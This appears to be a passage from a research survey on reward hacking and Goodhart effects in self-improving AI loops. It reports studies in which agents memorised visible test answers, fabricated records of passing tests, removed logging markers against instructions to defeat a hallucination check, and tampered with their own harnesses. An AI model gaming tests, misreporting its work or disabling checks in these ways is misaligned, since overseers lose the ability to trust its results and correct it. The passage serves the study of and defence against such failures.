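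Other work has shown that the true reward does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives wrong numbers but ranks every output correctly, so optimising it causes no decline. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible curves for best-of-n, in which the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They argue that it can change direction at most once, but this needs a further assumption, because a true reward that is high in two widely separated bands of proxy score would produce two peaks. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations with a log-normal discrepancy, the curve also changed direction twice, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

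How well the usual remedy, a penalty on KL divergence, works depends on the tails of the reward model's error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under such a penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Errors in the reward models tested in the paper appeared light-tailed, but errors in other sources of reward may not be.

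Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of preference judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If D is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln D, K)

Once the pressure K exceeds about ln D, up to a constant, where D is the number of comparisons, further pressure risks overoptimisation because the comparisons hold no more information to exploit. This limit grows slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only ln 500, or about 6.2. Experiments tested the dependence on D with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √ln D explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% if the gain were proportional to D. Plain ln D explained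 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and the experiments used neither human judges nor policy training.

### A geometric account and a rule for stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the curve turns. It describes each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase at a constant rate in a particular direction through this solid, and the angle θ between the two directions measures how wrong the proxy is.

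Suppose θ is 60°. Inside the solid, the optimiser moves straight in the proxy's direction, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Then it hits a face and has to slide along it. If the face turns the path by 45°, away from the true reward's direction, each unit still adds 0.71 to the proxy, but the path is now 105° from the true reward's direction, so each unit lowers the true reward by 0.26. The face plays the same role as the resource limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the two rewards can rise together until the optimiser reaches it.

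This picture gives a stopping rule that needs no measurement of the true reward, only an upper bound on θ. Stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the proxy's rate of gain in its own direction)

A path turned by an angle φ gains proxy reward at a rate of cos φ, and the true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. In the example, cos φ has dropped to 0.71 and sin θ is 0.87, so the optimiser stops at the face.

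Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards and does not estimate the rate in practical loops. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when *any* true reward within the angle θ could decline. If the real angle is larger than the assumed bound, the rule no longer guarantees that it will prevent a fall.

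Even a small error in the proxy can lead to a bad policy when the proxy is fully optimised. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy assigns a large reward to the final goal and a small one to an intermediate step. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step.

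*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a general reason to limit pressure. It proves that a proxy for outcomes can stay safe under a sufficiently capable optimiser only if it contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. The proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly, since most outcomes will be out of reach in any given environment. The basic proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, which is not true of real goals, though an extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value. The paper also proves that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with limited pressure does better than no optimisation, provided that the policies available at the start differ in value. It calls this result Goldilocks' Law.

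### What this predicts for side metrics

In the two-attribute example, the omitted skill, b, declines from the first step. By a = 5, b has lost 12% while the goal has risen 16%, and by the time the goal peaks, b has lost 28%. A side metric for b would have shown this decline long before the goal began to fall. More generally, if the goal increases with every attribute and none of the target's own attributes is falling, the goal cannot fall unless some omitted attribute falls. Omitted attributes that compete with the target should therefore start to fall before the goal does, or at the same time.

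How much warning a fall in b gives depends on the starting point. If the model starts with spare capacity, at a = 2 and b = 6, the loop can raise a to 8 without changing b. After that, each further gain in a lowers b, and the loss outweighs the gain, so b and the goal begin to fall at the same time. A decline in b also doesn't prove harm, as the first half of the table shows.

Another possible signal is the correlation between target and goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, defines a "Goodhart Divergence Metric" as the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. It should be near 1 for a healthy reward and drift towards 0 or below for a failing one. The true reward is rarely available, so in practice a side metric would have to stand in for it. Correlation alone can mislead, because in the benign case it fades among the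 top-scoring options while the goal keeps improving, so the level of the side metric is needed as well.

The resource argument also helps in choosing what to measure, because a metric that shares no resource with the target may stay flat while the goal declines. In autoresearch, the scarce resources are five minutes of training and whatever the model can learn in that time, so good metrics to add are performance on text unlike the validation set and performance after much longer training. For Woods's laptop model, the scarce resource was numerical precision, and testing tool calling after each round could have exposed the damage early.

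## How losses carry over from round to round

Each round starts from the version the last one kept, so it inherits any loss the gate did not measure. A later edit might repair the loss by chance, but the repair does not make the gate more likely to accept that edit. Tampering carries over in the same way as ordinary losses of ability, for example when an agent that edits its own code weakens one of its tests.

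### Accepted updates that halve the true score

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that such losses can build up even when the gate measures its target perfectly and nobody tries to cheat. Its example has 2k tasks. A program's timed score is the number of tasks it solves within a time limit T, and its true score is the number it solves eventually. The gate accepts any candidate whose timed score is higher than the incumbent's.

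After i rounds, the program solves the first i tasks at once and fails the last i. On the 2k − 2i tasks in between, it waits until the limit has passed and then gives the right answer. Its timed score is therefore i, and its true score is i + (2k − 2i) = 2k − i. With k = 3, the run goes as follows:

| Round | Solved in time (timed score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
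| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task that the program was solving after the time limit and breaks another such task. The broken task already added nothing to the timed score, so only the gain affects that score. Each round, the timed score rises by one task and the true score falls by one. This continues until no late successes remain, by which point the program has lost half its true score.

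Moser and colleagues recommend a small time budget in each round, for speed, and an occasional re-test with a larger one. In the example, a re-test with a budget longer than the program's delay would show five successes after the first round, down from six at the start. However, the proof works for any T, so whatever larger budget the designers fix in advance, another chain of updates has late successes that come after it. The paper leaves open how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the re-test schedule.

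The result is a constructed worst case. It proves that such chains exist but doesn't show how often a real loop would find one, and real proposers have no particular reason to write programs that sit idle. It also assumes that a late answer is worth as much as one that arrives on time. If users would give up waiting, the timed score may be the better measure of the goal. The nearest equivalent in autoresearch would be a script tuned for five minutes of training that performs worse in longer runs.

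Three theorems in the same paper cover single updates. Theorem 1 shows that if candidates can be any program, no automatic gate that always finishes can accept every true improvement and nothing else. A candidate could run the gate on its own code, then fail the task if the gate accepts it and solve the task if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. Theorem 2 extends this result to a search procedure that only has to return one improvement when the proposals contain one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code. Theorem 3 shows that limits on each program's running time, the number of proposals and the time taken to generate them make reliable search possible, but only relative to the timed score. The chain in the table respects all those limits and still drifts, so the limits do not prevent drift. None of the theorems covers a gate that consults a person.

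### Fresh judgements in every round

Repetition can also reduce drift. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, and often repeat this cycle. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating it reduces overoptimisation, in which the true reward rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues measured in a single round.

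The policy was a small Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. In each of four iterations, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better one. A new reward model then learned from these choices, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. Nearly every set-up ran with eight random seeds. The researchers varied what each iteration took over from earlier ones:

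| Taken over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest set, a sample from all sets, or all sets in full | All sets in full worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, the average or minimum of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference, though combining scores gained most from larger reward models |
| Starting policy | The latest policy, a blend of the latest and its own starting point, or the base policy from before any reinforcement learning | The base policy was the most robust |

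In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence in runs that restarted from the base policy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank with each iteration. Gains levelled off after about three iterations, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

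The improvement probably occurs because each new set of comparisons covers answers from the latest policy. If that policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the gold model scores the resulting answers lower, and the next reward model learns from the correction.

Runs that continued from the latest policy also received fresh judgements, but they overoptimised again in the second iteration, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had also made the policy's answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had a narrower range of answers to select from. Blending the latest policy with its starting point brought steady gains on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. The damage in these runs was in the policy's weights, and a better reward model could not easily undo it. Restarting removes such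 damage, but it also discards anything useful that the earlier policies learned, unless the preference data record it.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's verdicts were correct by definition, so the results probably make outside judgement look more reliable than it is.

### What a restart still passes on

If every round retrains the same base model, only the data can carry a loss forward. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses this design to separate the damage done by data from the damage done by drifting weights, testing two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations of synthetic text. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also restarts from the base model each round, but a strong labeller verifies every new batch of examples, and the batches accumulate instead of replacing one another.

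*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) examine loops that build their own training data. In Schröder's loop, the correct answers come from outside the model. The language model Qwen3-4B writes short programs in the language Lua and predicts each program's output four times, and an interpreter then runs the programs to get the actual output. Every program the model mispredicts at least once joins a growing pool. Each round trains a new adapter (a small set of added weights) on the whole pool, starting from the base model. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy across four separate runs rose from 8.3% for the base model to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% over three rounds.

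A new model can lose many of its predecessor's skills without a matching drop in average accuracy. On an older exam of 889 programs, the third-round models failed 14% to 30% of the items their predecessors had solved, even though their training data included everything the predecessors had learned from. Chance accounts for part of this loss. When Schröder retrained on identical data with another seed, 90 to 144 verdicts on the new exam changed, while average accuracy stayed about the same. A restart therefore prevents old damage in the weights from accumulating, but it does not guarantee that the new version keeps every skill of the old one.

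It is also unclear how much the rounds themselves contributed. A single training run on the same number of programs, all proposed by the base model, reached 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference is inconclusive. The older exam made the first round look far better than it was. It contained only items that the base model had failed when the items were selected, so almost any change to the model could look like progress. In the first round, the number of items solved on the older exam rose from 12 to between 92 and 131, while accuracy on the new exam hardly changed.

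### Errors that become training data

Shin and colleagues removed the interpreter. Their models, which have 14.2 million parameters, label hard problems by solving easier parts and joining the answers, then train on the results and move on to harder problems. This often works. In a navigation task, the model starts with routes through single rooms, and each of twelve rounds adds one room. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

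A difference of 20 points at the start matters so much because errors compound when predictions are joined. Suppose a 13-room label joins 13 separate predictions and is right only if all of them are. By a rough calculation, the better model would produce a correct label 0.994¹³, or about 92%, of the time. The weaker model would do so 0.799¹³, or about 5%, of the time, so its next version would learn mostly from wrong routes.

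Labels can also be wrong when all their parts are right. In an addition task, the rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 33 and 105, so the rule writes 33105 instead of 3405. When the loop trained on such labels, accuracy rose at first and then declined. Removing every problem with a carry between blocks restored the improvement, and the model still learned to solve such problems, perhaps because it had seen carries inside blocks.

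Removing bad labels did not help in a task where the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six ones, but the rule reports four because it takes the longer of the two separate runs. After filtering, no label covers a run that crosses the join and exceeds the longest run in either part. Overall accuracy was high, but it approached zero for runs three symbols longer than the longest run in either part, a loss that is visible only when accuracy is broken down by type of problem.

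The amount of training per round also matters. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model repeatedly labelled speech and trained on its own labels. With 50 passes over the data in each round, the quality of its emphasis labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one setting, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten passes gave the most stable results. Longer training probably fits the model more closely to its own mistakes before it labels the data again.

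Self-made labels can improve from round to round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy rose steadily over three iterations, while the method moved to harder maths problems. That result and the navigation task both suggest that a loop can rely on its own labels for a few rounds if the first labels are mostly right.

### When the model is its own judge

A loop can also let the model score its own answers, in which case the scorer changes along with the model. In a procedure that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question half the time, the correct answer 40% of the time and another wrong answer 10% of the time. With this reward and a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the current model, the best next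 policy squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | below 0.1% |

The model's average self-reward rises in every round. If the correct answer had started at 50%, the same arithmetic would have taken it to 97%. If training on one question did not affect the others, overall accuracy would therefore move towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right from the start. That can be a considerable gain, but accuracy would not rise above that share.

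Majority voting works similarly. The model answers each question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, find the same effect in a family of methods that reward confidence or agreement. Performance rose and then fell with every such method they tested, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the training settings.

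The calculation above explains the rise and the ceiling. The fall also requires that one set of weights answer every question, which lets a model earn full reward by giving the same answer to everything. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this collapse in a 7-billion-parameter maths model that answered each problem 32 times. In this setup, each training step is a round, and no gate can reject an update.

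At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as in a run trained on the correct answers. On the largest set, of over 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then dropped, while the run with correct answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped at the same point. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem.

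*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on science questions. After 846 steps, the model still worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's attempts gave the same answer.

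Most remedies bring in information from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which preserves peak performance but doesn't improve on it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human examples to a loop in which a model sets itself problems. He and colleagues report that training on small, specialised problem sets avoids collapse. They also obtained sustained improvement by basing rewards on checking answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve, although they call this evidence preliminary.

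Not every loop without outside data has declined. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that learns to reason about images was still improving at its fifth iteration, though five iterations may be too few to reveal a collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as still an open question when training without labels works.

### Higher accuracy, narrower ability

A loop that checks its outputs against reliable outside answers may still lose whatever those answers do not test. Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own outputs, using an answer key to separate right solutions from wrong ones. Some runs trained the model to imitate the right solutions, some trained it on pairs of right and wrong ones, and others alternated between the two methods. Accuracy generally rose for four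 or five rounds, then flattened or fell slightly. The older Llama 2 model, for example, went from 41.6% to 53.9% on school maths problems.

The researchers then measured three things that the answer key did not cover, using one of the models, Mistral-7B:

- New ability. They took the problems that later versions solved and the first version had failed, and gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once, which suggests that training had mostly made the model better at settling on answers it could already produce. On the multiple-choice test this is weak evidence, since guessing 64 times would also succeed.
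- Diversity. Solutions to the same problem became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This happened to both right and wrong solutions.
- Transfer. After training on school maths, models that had imitated right solutions, alone or in alternation with pairs, did worse on algebra problems from another test. Models that had learned only from pairs did better overall, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

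The answer key kept wrong solutions out of the next round's data, but it could not protect diversity, because correct solutions counted equally whether their method was common or rare. Methods that the current model seldom used therefore supplied little of the next round's training data.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, provide a more recent comparison. They ran two loops in which a model both sets tasks and solves them. Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) checks its answers by executing code, while R-Zero relies on majority votes. The table compares each starting model with the result of training without any supervisor (all figures in per cent):

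| Loop and starting model | Maths score | Resistance to reward hacking | Success of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 18.8 → 26.5 | 53.7 → 58.5 | 15.6 → 24.1 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5 7B | 37.0 → 41.5 | 56.1 → 36.6 | 20.9 → 19.7 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.9 → 39.1 | 58.5 → 53.7 | 18.2 → 21.1 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 20.2 → 43.0 | 73.2 → 65.9 | 13.7 → 15.6 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | 32.6 → 39.1 | 56.1 → 29.3 | 20.1 → 16.0 |
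| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B | 39.2 → 44.7 | 61.0 → 34.1 | 19.2 → 12.8 |

Maths improved in all six runs, and resistance to reward hacking fell in five. In the resistance test, the model sees a record of past interactions in which shortcuts, such as refunding every customer, earned high ratings. The test measures whether the model then takes the shortcut too. It has only 41 cases, so the declines of two or three cases for the two larger Coder models may be chance, but both R-Zero models lost eleven. R-Zero's reliance on its own votes may partly explain the larger drop, although it also started from different models. Harmful requests succeeded more often after three of the runs and less often after the other three, so training did not consistently make the models less safe.

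Shi and colleagues also repeated the runs with a supervisor, a separate language model that reviewed the tasks, reasoning and results, then added criticism to the instructions for the next step. The supervisor raised the larger R-Zero model's resistance score from 34.1% to 73.2% and hardly changed its maths score. A fixed set of written rules without the supervisor raised resistance only to 43.9%. The supervisor's own rules include a warning against needless freebies, which resemble the refunds in the test's customer-service cases. That overlap explains little of the improvement, since 14 of the 16 additional cases the model handled well concerned sales, medicine or finance.

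## How self-improving agents exploit their evaluators

Noise, omission and inherited losses can make a score diverge from its goal even when nothing in the loop targets the scoring process. An agent that reads its feedback and writes code can also exploit that process. A coding agent can raise its test pass rate by writing a better program, writing one that recognises the tests, or altering the code that records the results. All three raise the score that the gate compares, and repeating the evaluation does not expose the last two.

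Exploits also have an advantage in the search because honest work on a hard task tends to raise the score a few points at a time, while an exploit can bring it close to the maximum in one step. A gate that keeps the highest-scoring candidate then keeps the exploit, and later honest candidates have to beat a nearly perfect score. This resembles lock-in, except that the incumbent's advantage comes from the exploit rather than from luck.

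### Passing the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a score on visible tests overstates the quality of a program. The paper comes from Weco AI, a company that builds agents for automated research. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent must write a complete program from a specification. The programs range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000.

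The agent can run a visible set of tests, which check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so every task is solvable. The measure is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

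The researchers ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) under three search procedures, one of them modelled on autoresearch. Nearly all combinations achieved a near-perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under every procedure. Across runs, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap entirely. Longer searches did not close the gap either, and they often widened it in the worst cases.

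In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A gate based on the hidden tests would have chosen the compiler.

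Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the features failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is broader than the usual meaning. Tests that combine features are harder, so a programmer with no interest in the score would probably also do worse on them. The researchers added combined tests to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if agents could make the features work together but had no reason to. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though with only 11 hidden tests, each one is worth nine points. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from a lack of ability.

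A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision also had a gap, of 14.5 points. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 valid programs, and it compiled valid programs well. Almost all of its failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. An omission from the target, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, explains this gap without any exploit.

### Speed-ups that disappear in use

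Zhao and colleagues include an appendix on an earlier study that followed optimisation over 100 steps. Its agents worked on 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels (small programs that run a model's calculations on a graphics processor), and ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. For a kernel, the visible score was its speed when run alone, and the real score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. For the contest problems, the visible score came from a few test cases and the real score from the full set.

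The study counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the real one. This was true of 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The agents probably made most of the real improvements in the early steps, so later changes helped only the visible score.

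These figures are better evidence of how often the visible score was misleading than of how often agents cheated. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of training time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast. Training then speeds up by about 0.5%, which timing noise could hide, and the study would count the change as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, the study could count a solution as reward hacking only because it overfit the visible test cases.

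Agents in the study also reviewed their own work for signs of exploitation. When each new best score triggered a review, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason why only 15% would work, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

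### An agent that disabled a check

The agents in both of these studies edited solutions to tasks, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a coding agent edit its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, and the parent writes a modified version of itself. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

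Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The loop produced real improvements, since the best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that was not used in the run, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

In a separate experiment, the agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that invented a record of passing tests. That record became part of the agent's later input, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

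The researchers set the loop to stop the agent from inventing tool use. The agent's code added a marker to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checking function relied on those markers to identify invented tool use. The score ran from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. One agent reached 1.67 without exploiting the score; its ancestors had learned to detect invented tool use and tried various ways to remove it. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the function no longer detected invented tool use, although the fault remained.

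The researchers hid the checking function from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues report that exploitation was more frequent when it was visible. Hiding the function did not prevent exploitation, because it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the exploit through the archive's record of every code change. One experiment with three tasks cannot show how common such exploits are.

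### An audit of what agents change

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for harness tampering in the published records of five systems. Harness tampering is an edit to an agent's harness, or scaffold, that makes the agent look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule that keeps the process trustworthy.

The audit gives each finding two labels. One names the operation that the edit affects: execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or propagation (passing information to later rounds). The other names the obligation that the edit violates:

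| Obligation | Condition that must hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure |
| Authorisation and access | An action stays within its permitted limits |
| Protected artefacts | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
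| Provenance | Each item carries the correct source and version |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing when a decision is made |

For example, an edit that saves a perfect score instead of the measured accuracy is labelled as affecting recording and violating representational fidelity. Neither label depends on what the agent intended or whether the edit raised the agent's score.

Real code changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested possible auditors on changes with known answers. A language model inserted pairs of edits into recorded changes. The two edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one was tampering. The auditor they chose, the language model GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Its findings on the real records were as follows:

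| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case because its agents edit their task files and shared settings rather than their own harness.

Tampering often persisted. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, tampering from the first ten rounds was still present in final agents after 80 to 100 rounds. Runs of 20 rounds or fewer accumulated little tampering, and none was found in some of AFlow's final agents.

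The type of tampering also varied by system. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings affected evaluation, and in ADAS, 42% affected execution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% affected recording, where the agent in the separate experiment also disabled the check. An audit of scoring code alone would therefore miss much of the tampering.

The rates are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits and a round contains ten independent edits, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. Ordinary edits are probably easier to recognise as harmless than edits designed to resemble tampering, which would lower that figure. Systems that make larger changes per round may look worse because each round contains more edits. The auditor also misses about a quarter of tampering.

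Zhang and colleagues reviewed their own agents and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. The tampering found in the audit does not necessarily contradict this, since a careless edit that drops a log entry counts as tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements also carried over to another benchmark, so tampering does not mean that all the gains were false.

### A loop in which reward hacking declined

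*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop whose agents exploited their scores less as the run went on. The system, AIDE², has two levels. At the lower level, a research agent improves the code for a task and sees a score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it chooses one solution to return. At the upper level, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

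The gate ignores the visible scores. It runs each new version of the research agent on a fixed set of T tasks, then scores the returned solutions on private data that the research agent never sees. The grade of agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ private score of the solution that a returns for task t

A rewrite becomes the new incumbent only if it beats the best grade so far. A rewrite that makes the research agent better at exploiting visible scores will tend to get a lower grade, because the agent will use part of its budget on solutions that do poorly on the private data. The tasks cover machine learning, contest-style algorithms and agent design, so a trick that works on only one task adds little to the average.

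In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human development, scored 0.749. The private grade is hidden from the research agent, but it is the upper loop's target metric. Some of the rise may therefore be luck that selection favoured, as with any noisy score. Four benchmarks that played no part in selection provide a better test (higher is better on all four):

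| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The final agent beat the starting agent on every benchmark, including WeatherBench 2, where the task is to improve a weather model. The selection tasks included no problems of this type. But WeatherBench 2 consists of only one task with three runs per agent, and the starting agent's results varied widely.

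The two rewrites that the loop accepted after step 47 brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. The agent from step 47 did slightly better than the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 and slightly worse on FML-Bench, but all three differences are within measurement error.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which was not among the selection tasks. They inserted each optimised kernel into the training of a larger model. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast alone but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. With 38 combinations of kernel and model, the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine cases, and the final agent beat the human-built one by about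 three. Noqta, a technology website, gives different figures for the same comparison, but in the same order: 63% for the starting agent, 42% for the human-built one and 34% for the final one.

It is unclear which rewrites caused the decline. One plausible cause is the final agent's instructions, which remind the model that private data will determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Noqta also credits a rule against unusually high scores, but Srikanth and colleagues found that this rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

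AIDE² also repaired a fault in its evaluation. One task's private scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. The patch shows that the agent's code could affect the private evaluation, so the two were not fully separated.

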